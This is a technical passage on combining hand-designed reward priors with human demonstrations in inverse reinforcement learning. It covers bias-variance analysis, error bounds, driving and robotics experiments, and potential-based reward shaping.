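Each of these methods has a setting that controls how strongly the hand-designed reward influences the result, such as the variance of a Gaussian, the slack in SHAIL or the number of training steps. Too much influence preserves the engineer's mistakes, which cause *bias*, an error that stays the same whichever demonstrations the learner gets. Too little makes the result depend on which few demonstrations the learner gets, which causes *variance*, an error that changes from one set of demonstrations to the next.

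### One reward weight

Suppose the true weight of passenger comfort is $\theta$. From $n$ demonstrations alone, the learner gets an estimate $X$ that is right on average and has variance $v = s^2/n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of an estimate from a single demonstration. The engineer's value is $\theta + b$, so $b$ is the engineer's mistake. The learner averages the two and gives the engineer's value a share $w$ between 0 and 1. (Until now $w$ stood for the reward weights; from here on it is the prior's share.)

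The error of this average is $wb + (1-w)(X-\theta)$. Squaring it and averaging over all possible sets of demonstrations removes the cross term, because $X-\theta$ is zero on average. This leaves the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2v$$

The left-hand term is the squared bias and the right-hand term is the variance. A larger share raises the bias and lowers the variance, and the sum is smallest at

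$$w^* = \frac{v}{v+b^2}$$

This is never exactly zero, and *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021) reports the same for averages of this kind in general. Even a poor guess deserves a little weight, but how little depends on $b$, which nobody knows. A share other than the best one can still help. The error is below $v$, its value without a prior, whenever

$$b^2 < v\,\frac{2-w}{w}$$

With $b = 2$, $s = 4$ and four demonstrations, $v$ is 4 and the best share is 0.5, which gives an error of 2, compared with 4 without a prior. At that share, the prior increases the error if the engineer's mistake is larger than about 3.5. With 100 demonstrations and $b$ still 2, $v$ falls to 0.16. Keeping the share at 0.5 then gives an error of 1.04, nearly all of it from bias, which is more than six times the error without a prior.

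IRL theory supports the assumption that variance falls as $1/n$. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the squared error of the learned weights falls at this rate when the reward is linear in known features and $n$ is large enough. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when outcomes are predictable and the demonstrators fit the model. They count the error in a weight more if that weight has more effect on behaviour. Measured this way, the squared error is proportional, up to constant factors, to the KL divergence between the trajectories that the learned weights and the best-fitting weights produce, so it is a reasonable measure of how differently the agent will behave, at least in the environment where it learned.

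For the taxi drivers on the way to the airport, large-sample theory gives $s = 0.5$ for the weight on minutes, but this formula is only approximate when there are few trips. If each driver takes the faster route with probability 0.8, all ten do so 11% of the time, and a fit without a prior then pushes the weight towards minus infinity. With the engineer's guess of −0.1 as the prior mean and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted weight is −0.22.

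### Fixed shares and fixed strengths

A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ does not fix the share. It gives the engineer's value a share of

$$w = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n\sigma^2}$$

which falls as demonstrations accumulate. The share is the best possible one at every $n$ if $\sigma$ equals the size of the engineer's mistake. With $\sigma = 2$ and 100 demonstrations, the share has fallen to about 0.04 and the error is 0.154, slightly less than the 0.16 without a prior. The table gives the mean squared error for $s = 4$.

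| Demonstrations | No prior | Share fixed at 0.5, $b=2$ | Gaussian prior with $\sigma=2$, $b=2$ | Gaussian prior with $\sigma=2$, $b=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 23.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.154 | 0.201 |

Substituting the Gaussian share into the condition above gives $b^2 < v + 2\sigma^2$. If the engineer's mistake is smaller than about $1.4\sigma$, the prior helps at every sample size. If the mistake is larger, the prior hurts once there are enough demonstrations, but the harm fades, because the squared bias eventually falls as $1/n^2$ and the variance only as $1/n$.

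Setting $\sigma$ too high is safer than setting it too low. With four demonstrations, the learner's error would be 4 without a prior. If the mistake is 2, doubling $\sigma$ from 2 to 4 raises the error from 2 to 2.7, still well below 4. If the mistake is really 6, the same change lowers the error from 10 to 4.

A program can keep the prior's share of the weight constant by accident. Many programs minimise the average loss per demonstration plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the prior. Averaging divides the total loss by the number of demonstrations $n$, so if $\lambda$ stays constant as demonstrations accumulate, the prior's share does too. To get a Gaussian prior of constant strength, the programmer has to make $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$ or replace the average loss with the sum.

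### Mistakes that all demonstrators share

So far the demonstrations have been right on average. Suppose instead that they all err in the same direction, so that $X$ averages $\theta + c$. This could happen because all the drivers have the same bad habit, or because the learner assumes the wrong model of how they choose. The error becomes

$$\text{MSE} = \left(wb + (1-w)c\right)^2 + (1-w)^2v$$

More demonstrations shrink $v$ but not $c$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem also covers the case where no reward in the learner's class explains the demonstrations. The estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights at the same $1/n$ rate. Those may not be the right weights, so with more demonstrations the estimate can concentrate around the wrong ones.

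What the prior can do about this depends on the signs of the two mistakes. With $b = 2$ and $c = -1$, a share of one third cancels them exactly. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, any use of the prior adds bias. If the signs are unrelated, the cross term vanishes on average and $c^2$ simply joins the variance, so the best share is

$$w^* = \frac{v+c^2}{v+c^2+b^2}$$

For $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the prior's weight approaches 0.2 as the number of demonstrations grows, so the prior should keep some influence no matter how many demonstrations there are. A Gaussian prior of constant strength loses its influence as demonstrations accumulate, and the learner ends up reproducing the demonstrators' mistake.

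The signs of the two biases may well be related. If the engineer who wrote the reward also drives the car for the demonstrations, or tuned the reward by watching the same drivers, the hand-designed reward and the demonstrations are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and combining them won't correct the error they share.

### Several weights at once

A reward function usually has several weights. For three or more, James and Stein showed in 1961 how to pull the estimates towards a reference point without knowing $b$, by an amount computed from the data, so that the total expected squared error always falls, however bad the reference point is. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not apply to any single quantity. *Optimal Model Averaging* notes that the classical version also requires the estimates to be normally distributed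 and uncorrelated, with equal variances. Reward weights learned from demonstrations rarely meet these conditions. For example, if faster routes also tend to have fewer turns, the errors in the weights on speed and turns are correlated.

A prior can reduce the total error while making a safety-critical weight less accurate. Suppose an engineer gets nine weights exactly right and a tenth, the collision penalty, wrong by 10. The engineer's mean squared error across the ten weights is then 10, so a prior with one shared variance might reasonably use $\sigma^2 = 10$. With $v = 4$ for every weight, the total error falls from 40 to 28.6, but the error in the collision penalty rises from 4 to 10.2. Giving each weight its own variance could prevent this, but only if someone suspects that the collision penalty is wrong.

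The variance $v$ also differs between weights, because some features rarely affect a choice. Earlier theory of how many demonstrations IRL needs understated this problem. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it assumed a perfectly rational expert, so seeing each state once was enough to determine the best policy. Even under that assumption, covering rare states can take many demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the chance that $N$ demonstrations miss at least one of the states the expert visits is at most the number of those states times $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that one demonstration visits the rarest of them. With 100 states and $p$ at 1%, it takes about 760 demonstrations to bring this bound down to 5%. When the experts are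 imperfect, seeing each state once is no longer enough. The prior should therefore have a larger share for features that matter only in rare states, provided that the engineer's guess is equally good there.

### What the guarantees cover

Kuzborskij and Orabona (2014), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, studied the same trade-off for ordinary prediction problems. Their learner fits $m$ labelled examples while staying close to an existing predictor, the *source*. With a squared loss, this is again a Gaussian prior centred on the source. They bound how far the error on new examples can exceed the error on the training examples. With a good source, this bound shrinks as $1/m$ while $m$ is small, so ten times the data makes it ten times smaller. With a useless source, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the same improvement takes a hundred times the data.

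In these bounds, a source is good if it predicts well on the new task by itself, even if its weights are far from the true ones. The equivalent test for a hand-designed reward is how well it predicts the demonstrators' choices before any correction. This is easy to measure but can be misleading. A reward with a badly wrong collision penalty may predict careful drivers' choices almost perfectly, because they never come near a collision. The bounds also don't guarantee that the error itself is small. A strong pull towards a bad source can leave the error high on both training and new examples.

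For imitation, Judah and colleagues proved a bound that relates the error directly to the quality of the hand-designed reward. Judah and colleagues consider a learner that picks from a finite set of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. It receives $N$ demonstrations, discards every policy that disagrees with any of them, and returns the remaining policy with the highest hand-designed return. Its error is the probability that it departs from the expert at least once during a random expert trajectory. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

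$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

where $K$ is the number of policies that the hand-designed reward ranks at or above the expert's.

A single policy with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $N$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The expert's policy always agrees with the demonstrations, so the learner never discards it and never returns a policy ranked below it. The learner could therefore return at most $K$ policies with error above $\varepsilon$, and the probability that any of them agrees with every demonstration is at most $Ke^{-\varepsilon N}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

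Without a hand-designed reward, the same argument applies, but the total number of policies replaces $K$. Suppose the reward cuts one million policies to one thousand, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The logarithm then falls from 16.8 to 9.9. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the learner needs about 99 demonstrations instead of 168, which is about 41% fewer, although the reward rules out 99.9% of the policies.

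$K$ can't exceed the total number of policies, so even the worst possible reward never makes the bound worse. It can still make the error worse, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. Suppose that after 20 demonstrations ten policies remain: the expert's, eight with an error of 1%, and one with an error of 10%. A learner that picks one of them at random has an average error of 1.8%. A learner that picks the one the hand-designed reward ranks highest has an error of 10% if the reward ranks the worst policy first. With a million policies, the bound without a hand-designed reward is 84%, so both errors are well below it.

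The theorem also describes a more idealised learner than SHAIL, which has slack, local optima and stochastic policies. Judah and colleagues therefore tested SHAIL with a reward that was partly wrong. Their simulated expert liked to tailgate small cars, but the reward penalised all tailgating. SHAIL did worse than with a consistent reward, but on new data it still beat pure imitation, both at predicting the expert's actions and in total return under the expert's own reward. The rest of the reward, which penalised collisions and driving on the shoulder, was correct, so the test shows only that a mostly correct prior can help despite one mistake.

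In another of their experiments, on handwriting recognition, the hand-designed reward helped only once the demonstrations covered the alphabet. This reward penalised letter pairs that are rare in English. It gave no advantage at first, probably because the learner had not yet seen every letter and could not have recognised the missing ones anyway. The result is a reason not to rely too much on the one-weight formula, which implies that a good prior helps most when data are scarce.

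The elimination argument needs deterministic policies. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step tasks that can have several correct answers, and shows that picking a reward that agrees with the data is not enough for them. Suppose one candidate reward accepts only the left lane and another accepts both lanes. An expert who always drives on the left agrees with both, so a learner that picks the second may drive on the right, however many demonstrations it sees.

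Their solution gives each candidate reward some votes. The learner picks the answer with the most votes and then sees a correct answer from the expert. It removes every reward that rejects the expert's answer, and doubles the votes of each reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's. The total number of votes never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as many votes as the expert's, but the true reward's votes double with every mistake. If there are $N$ candidates and each starts with one vote, the learner can therefore make at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million candidates.

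Joshi and colleagues start with equal votes, but the proof also works if the starting votes are prior probabilities. If the true reward has prior probability $p$, the limit on mistakes is $\log_2(1/p)$. A prior that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand lowers the limit from 19 to 9, and one that gives it one in a billion raises it to 29. In this setting, a bad prior raises the limit only modestly unless it rules out the true reward.

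These numbers assume that every demonstration is correct. With imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates, and the guaranteed gap between learner and demonstrator shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) recovers the faster $1/m$ rate if the learner may give two or more answers and is judged only on the best one. This suits a program that suggests code, but not a self-driving car, which can choose only one lane at a time.

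### Choosing the prior strength

The most common way to choose the prior's strength is to hold back some demonstrations, fit the reward to the rest at several strengths, and keep the strength that best predicts the held-back demonstrations. With very little data, the learner can hold back one demonstration at a time and average the prediction errors, which gives the *leave-one-out error*. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, showed that this error approaches the true error faster when the source hypothesis, which serves as the prior, suits the new task, so the method can work even with a small training set.

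Using held-back demonstrations to choose the prior's strength can still be very noisy. Suppose four demonstrations each give a normally distributed measurement of the reward weight, with standard deviation $s = 4$, and the engineer's value is off by $b = 2$. Each demonstration is held back in turn and predicted in two ways, by the engineer's value and by the average of the other three. The engineer's value is better by 1.3 in squared error on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 12, so the comparison often favours the worse predictor. Held-back demonstrations also contain any mistake that all the demonstrators share. A learner that copies the mistake predicts them better, so the procedure favours too weak a prior.

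Another option is to estimate the engineer's mistake from the gap between the engineer's value and $X$. On average, the square of this gap is $v + b^2$, the denominator of the best share. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) describes a method that uses this fact. For a single weight, however, one gap is too little data for a reliable estimate. With four demonstrations, $b = 2$ and normally distributed errors, using the estimated share gives an error of about 3.5, compared with 4 without the prior and 2 with the best share. With $b = 4$, the error is about 5.8, which is worse than using no prior.

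*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* proposes, among other methods, giving the prior a fixed share of the weight only if it passes a statistical test. With little data, any such test can miss large mistakes in the prior. In the example with $b = 4$, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the engineer's value only about half the time.

A *hierarchical prior* treats $\sigma$ as unknown and learns it from many weights or many tasks. If the same engineer has written rewards for 50 delivery routes, we can use the gaps on the first 49 to estimate how far to trust the fiftieth. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) applied a related idea to neural networks in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, although their prior came from other tasks and not from an engineer. They searched for initial weights from which a few gradient steps on a new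 task's demonstrations lead to a good reward. For a linear model, taking a few steps from these weights approximates using a Gaussian prior centred on them.

They tested it on navigation tasks in simulated homes, with about 1,000 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. In homes from the training tasks, the agent succeeded in 77% of new tasks with the learned prior and 65% with a network trained from scratch. Ordinary pre-training on the same earlier tasks reached only 61%, which was worse than using no prior. In a separate test on small maps, training from scratch performed as well as the learned prior once there were about 20 demonstrations.

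The hierarchical approach assumes that future mistakes will resemble past ones. An engineer who has been slightly wrong about comfort on 49 routes may forget to account for a level crossing on the fiftieth. The small variance learned from the earlier routes would then make that mistake hard to correct.

The simplest option is to decide in advance that the prior's influence will decay. A Gaussian prior of constant strength has this effect, as do the fading penalties that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use with preference comparisons. Decay limits the long-run harm from a bad prior, but a schedule depends on the amount of data, not on how much information they contain. A hundred recordings of the same driver on the same commute may hold little more information than ten. The formula $v = s^2/n$ assumes independent demonstrations, so a learner that counts all hundred discounts the prior too early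 and learns that one driver's habits.

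## Learning from few, partial or imperfect demonstrations

A large set of demonstrations can still miss most of the situations an agent will meet. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) describes a year of recordings in which 13 people drove a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. The researchers took over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each from more than 120 kilometres of driving. The map around the cart is 25 metres square and has 10,000 cells, of which a straight 15-metre path crosses about 60, or 0.6%. Most of the other cells are also far from any path the model plans, so they give maximum-entropy IRL no error signal.

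A neural network can apply what it learned near the path to similar places elsewhere. However, laser points spread out with distance, so the same kerb produces a different pattern from further away. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a network only on the demonstrations, its cost maps contained noise and false obstacles. To address this, they first trained the network to copy the hand-written map.

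### What the hand-written map added

They compared the hand-written cost map with a network trained only on demonstrations and a network trained on both the map and demonstrations. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the drivers' real paths are under each cost map. The modified Hausdorff distance measures how far those paths lie from paths sampled from the model. Lower values are better on both metrics.

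| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Demonstrations only | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Hand-written map, then demonstrations | 46.8 | 0.182 |

The demonstrations alone account for 92% of the total improvement in likelihood and 65% of the improvement in distance. The hand-written map probably adds less here because both measures concern paths people drove, where the demonstrations are already informative. The paper gives one number per model and no spread across training runs, so the smaller differences could partly be luck.

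Another test measured safety more directly. The researchers mixed real paths, held back from training, with artificial paths that led to collisions, and checked which ones each cost map accepted. The hand-written map had the highest precision, meaning that it accepted the fewest collision paths relative to safe ones, but it also rejected many paths that people had driven safely. A network pretrained on the hand-written map and then trained on demonstrations was considerably more precise than one trained on demonstrations alone. The pretrained network came close to the hand-written map's precision while accepting far more of the safe paths. The demonstrations therefore mainly taught it where the hand-written map was too cautious.

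Some of the map's mistakes come from its threshold on height differences. Slopes that the cart can climb can exceed the threshold, so the map shows them as blocked. In an underpass, the laser hits both the floor and the ceiling, so the map shows a blocked path. Stairs can stay below the threshold, so the map shows them as passable. After training on demonstrations, the pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, and it widened obstacles only as far as the cart needed. The evidence for these corrections is a few example images, not a count over many scenes.

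Training raises the reward where people drive more often than the model predicts and lowers it where they drive less often, so demonstrations can correct rewards that are too low or too high. People drove up the slopes, so the reward there rose. Nobody drove down the stairs, but the hand-written map gave them too high a reward and the planner would have routed the cart over them, so the reward there fell. Training can correct the reward directly only in places that a driver or the planner visits. If the map wrongly shows a path as blocked and no driver uses it, the planner avoids it too, and the network can correct the mistake only by generalising from other places.

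Incomplete demonstrations can also erase correct parts of the prior. For this study, the researchers cut the trajectories to about 13 metres, and every learned map, with or without pretraining, showed extra obstacles beyond that distance, where the prior had none. The planner sometimes went further than 13 metres but the recordings never did. Training therefore lowered the reward there, as it did for the stairs, as if the demonstrators had avoided the area. Wulfmeier and colleagues present the cut-off as a way to set how far the vehicle should trust its sensors.

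A hand-written map covers every cell, so it can also be wrong in every cell. *Watch This* found that the hand-written map failed badly when the sensors were misaligned, while networks trained on demonstrations kept working. A network first trained to reproduce the hand-written map from misaligned data would start with those errors everywhere, and the demonstrations would correct them mainly near the driven paths.

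### Recent driving and off-road systems

Researchers still use this two-stage approach. According to *Trailblazer* (2025), a paper on off-road navigation, many methods that refine cost maps with human demonstrations depend on networks trained on hand-written maps. But *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that the best weights for a hand-designed map of terrain geometry differed so much between sites that no single setting transferred. If an engineer tuned the prior at one site, demonstrations at the next would have to correct it.

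Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, argue against training on the whole map. A moving car cannot reach many of the cells in the next few seconds, and training on them draws effort away from the paths it could take. Their planner samples trajectories that the car could physically drive and learns a cost for each. For each sampled trajectory $i$, the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; C^* - C_i + m_i\right)$$

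where $C^*$ is the learned cost of the expert's trajectory, $C_i$ is the learned cost of the alternative, and $m_i$ is the margin by which the alternative should cost more. The margin grows with distance from the expert's path and increases sharply if the alternative hits something or leaves the road.

Suppose one alternative path runs 20 centimetres to the left of the expert's path on clear road, and another runs 20 centimetres to the right and clips a parked car. A loss based only on distance would treat them the same. The hand-written collision rule requires a much higher cost for the path that hits the car, even though no driver demonstrated the crash.

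On recorded real-world drives, this planner had a lower collision rate than two existing systems, SparseDrive and Alpamayo. The planners differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the collision rule. Abouelazm and colleagues differ from the 2016 approach on how much of the map needs a training signal, but both approaches use hand-written rules to cover behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

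Some recent methods add supervision to IRL without using a hand-designed prior in this sense. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) extends adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and derives a reward from that classifier. It also trains the agent to copy the expert's actions and, where possible, pulls the learned reward towards the environment's true reward. The experiments measure success by that same true reward, so they cannot test a prior that is wrong. The pull acts directly on the learned reward only for states and actions in the demonstrations. On a benchmark in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a moderate pull helped, but using it as the only training signal for the reward made the results worse.

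They also trained on records of online poker, without reward data. These records have a different gap, which is that they don't show which hands an expert gives up, because players who fold do not reveal their cards. More records of the same kind would not fill this gap. A hand-written rule about weak hands could at least provide a starting point.

### Simple rewards and small data sets

SHAIL provides more direct evidence about small data sets. It maximises a hand-designed reward among policies that agree closely with the demonstrations. Judah and colleagues tested it with simulated experts and repeated each experiment 50 times. In their driving task, the car travels at constant speed and changes between three lanes and two shoulders. One expert preferred the right-hand lane and kept a safe distance, and another tended to tailgate small cars. The hand-designed reward penalised only collisions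 and driving on the shoulder.

SHAIL predicted the careful expert's actions in new situations better than pure imitation did, especially when there were few demonstrations. An agent that only maximised the hand-designed reward also did better than pure imitation at first, but imitation soon overtook it as the data grew. The reward and the demonstrations complement each other here, because a rule against collisions does not specify which lane the expert prefers, and a few demonstrations of careful driving contain little information about how to avoid a crash.

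Splitting the task between the hand-designed reward and the demonstrations also helped in cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The hand-designed reward covered only balancing, so the learner had to get the position from the demonstrations. One expert stayed near the middle of the track, and another balanced the pole at a particular spot to one side. SHAIL performed best overall with both experts.

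In handwriting recognition, an agent trained only on the penalty for rare letter pairs did very poorly, because the penalty gives no information about which shape is which letter. Once the demonstrations covered the alphabet, an agent trained only by imitation began to guess rare pairs more often, and the penalty kept SHAIL from doing the same.

When Judah and colleagues added the mistaken penalty for all tailgating, SHAIL still reproduced the demonstrated actions about as well as pure imitation did, largely because it requires a minimum level of agreement with the demonstrations. The penalty could therefore do most of its harm in situations the demonstrations did not cover, but SHAIL still outperformed pure imitation there.

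### Correcting a policy through interventions

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on interventions rather than full demonstrations. MEReQ learns only a correction to the unknown reward behind an existing policy. In a highway simulation, the existing policy drove fast and avoided collisions, and the expert also wanted it to stay in the right-hand lane. In a robot task, the existing policy pushed a wine bottle to a goal, touching it at any height, but the expert wanted it to push near the base so the bottle would not tip over.

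They compared MEReQ with two versions of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which estimates the complete reward. One version started from the existing policy and the other from a random one. The table shows how many time steps of expert control each method needed before the expert was in control less than 5% of the time.

| Task and expert | MEReQ | IRL started from the existing policy | IRL from scratch |
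|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated expert | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human expert | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle on a real robot, human expert | 423 | 564 | 879 |

The simulated results are averages over eight random seeds, and each human result comes from only three trials. MEReQ needed the fewest steps in every row, though for the simulated bottle task its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of IRL started from the existing policy.

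In that task the researchers also knew the expert's reward, so they could measure policy quality directly. The mean return was −115.9 for the expert, −140.5 for MEReQ, −214.1 for IRL started from the existing policy, and −231.1 for IRL from scratch. MEReQ thus closed 79% of the gap between IRL from scratch and the expert, while starting IRL from the existing policy closed 15%.

In the simulated bottle task, the benefit of that head start faded after one round of data collection, and the expert then had to intervene as often as with IRL from scratch. Ordinary IRL trains the policy on a newly estimated reward, and nothing in its objective preserves what the old policy did well. The expert still took fewer steps in total than with IRL from scratch, but the confidence intervals for the two totals also overlap.

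Not all of MEReQ's lead comes from learning a correction. MEReQ also counts stretches without expert intervention as approved behaviour. Without them, its mean return fell to −184.7, cutting its lead over IRL started from the existing policy by 60%. In both tasks, the existing reward was incomplete but not wrong, since the expert's reward kept all its terms and added one. These conditions favour a prior, and a harmful term in the existing reward would have been a harder test.

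### Slips, shared habits and neglected features

With more demonstrations, random mistakes such as braking slightly too late on one trip and too early on the next average out, but habits that all the demonstrators share do not.

Unlike Qiao and Beling, Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the expert fall short of the best policy. Their method weighs this shortfall against how far the learned cost moves from the prior. If the prior has enough weight, the learner can attribute an occasional slip to error instead of changing the cost to fit it. But the expert can also seem to fall short because of a preference that the engineer overlooked, and the method has no separate way to recognise such a preference.

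A demonstrator may also neglect something that matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The recordings look the same whether the person does not care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as

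$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, f_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true weight of feature $i$, $f_i(\tau)$ is its total over the trajectory, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the demonstrator attends to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the behaviour, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish a weight of zero from an attention of zero. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL assumes equal attention to every feature and concludes that the neglected one does not matter.

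This can override a correct prior. Suppose the true weight on distance from the laptop is 1, the engineer chose 1, and the demonstrators ignore the laptop, so that estimates from their demonstrations average 0. If an estimate from a single demonstration has a standard deviation of 2 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, four demonstrations lower the learned weight to 0.5 on average and 36 lower it to 0.1, so more data makes the result worse. If the learner used the correct value $\beta_i = 0$ for this feature, the demonstrations would not count as evidence about its weight, which would stay at 1.

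Merker and colleagues try to find features that demonstrators neglected. A person who attends to a feature tends to keep it fairly constant, so they look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. To decide what counts as wide, they simulate demonstrators who optimise or ignore each feature. Irrelevant features also vary widely, so they first use a language model to remove those that most people would not care about in the task. The robot then names the suspect feature and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When fitting the reward, the method gives a high $\beta_i$ to the features that people probably attended to in each batch, and a low one to the rest.

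In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that did not account for one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. The robot generally recovered the true reward faster with the targeted requests than with requests about random features. But when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, the learned reward did well from the start, because demonstrations that accounted for the other three features could also happen to keep the cup low.

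The researchers also asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. Before each batch of new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. The researchers scored the learned reward by the true return of the trajectories it ranked highest, scaled by the range of possible returns. Naming the feature raised this score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour.

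The improvement depended on how the learner used the new data. Without the different values of $\beta_i$, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the researchers used those values for all three groups, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Still, after hearing the feature's name, most people said they had emphasised it, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the method can detect neglect in real people.

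None of these experiments included a hand-designed reward, but one could help the robot decide what to ask. If the engineer gave distance from the laptop a large weight but that distance varies widely across the demonstrations, the robot should ask before lowering the weight.

### Priors learned from other tasks

Demonstrations of related tasks can also supply a prior. Xu and colleagues learned one from about 1,000 household tasks, and it helped most with harder tasks. With five demonstrations of a new task in a familiar house, the prior raised the agent's success rate from 42% to 52% when it had to fetch an object and carry it somewhere, and from 88% to 91% when the agent only had to reach a target. In houses absent from training, overall success rose from 77% to 83%.

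In a separate test, the agent learned from pictures of small maps, then had to act after the researchers rearranged the objects. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the competing methods overfitted, doing well on the original map but poorly on the rearranged one. The learned prior worked with fewer demonstrations because it already encoded, from other tasks, which visual cues tend to matter.

This prior is a good starting point but a poor reward on its own. With no demonstrations of the new task, and so no information about the target, the agent succeeded only 21% of the time in familiar houses. A hand-designed reward for a known task can guide behaviour without demonstrations, as the penalties for collisions and driving on the shoulder did in Judah and colleagues' driving task.

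Ordinary pre-training on the household tasks did worse than using no prior, even though pre-training on a hand-written map helped the golf cart. A likely reason is that the cart's map described the same task as the demonstrations, while the earlier tasks had conflicting goals. On the small maps, for example, an object could be the target in one task and an obstacle in another, so a reward fitted to the average of all tasks would suit few of them.

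A learned prior means the engineer doesn't have to write a reward, but it requires demonstrations of many related tasks and has the same gaps they do. If none of the earlier homes had a staircase, the prior would contain no direct evidence that falling down one is dangerous, whereas an engineer could include a penalty for it.

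## Guiding what the agent explores while its reward is corrected

Unlike recorded demonstrations, preference comparisons and interventions depend on the agent, because people judge the behaviour it produces. The agent trains on the current reward, people judge the resulting trajectories, the learner corrects the reward, and the agent trains again. In the first round, the learner has not yet corrected the reward, so the agent tries whatever scores well under the hand-designed one.

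If the engineer's collision penalty is so large that the car learns to stay parked, people end up comparing one parked car with another, and their answers contain no information about lane changes. A reward that gets the car moving, even badly, gives them something to correct. A hand-designed reward therefore affects both the agent's goal and which behaviors it tries, and it can help with one while hurting the other.

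### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers often add extra rewards as hints, which researchers call *reward shaping*, but the agent may pursue the hints instead of the task. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) retells the case of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

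$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem says that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential is. To see why, add up the discounted hints over $N$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

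If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term with $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at a depot and 10 near the destination. Driving to the destination adds 9 points. Driving back one step later subtracts 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9, so a round trip gains nothing.

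Ng and colleagues also proved that for any hint that depends on the transition but does not have this form, there is some environment and reward for which every policy that is optimal with the hint is suboptimal without it. An engineer who knows the environment well may still be able to use other hints without causing this problem.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ then remains and depends on where the agent finished. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every state that ends the task. For example, ignoring discounting, the car's one point per 100 metres is a shaping reward whose potential is the distance driven. Without the remedy, a car that crashes halfway, at a potential of 25, keeps 25 points and scores higher than a parked car. With the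 remedy, the crashed car loses all 25 points. A car that completes the trip also loses its 50 points, so arriving needs a separate reward.

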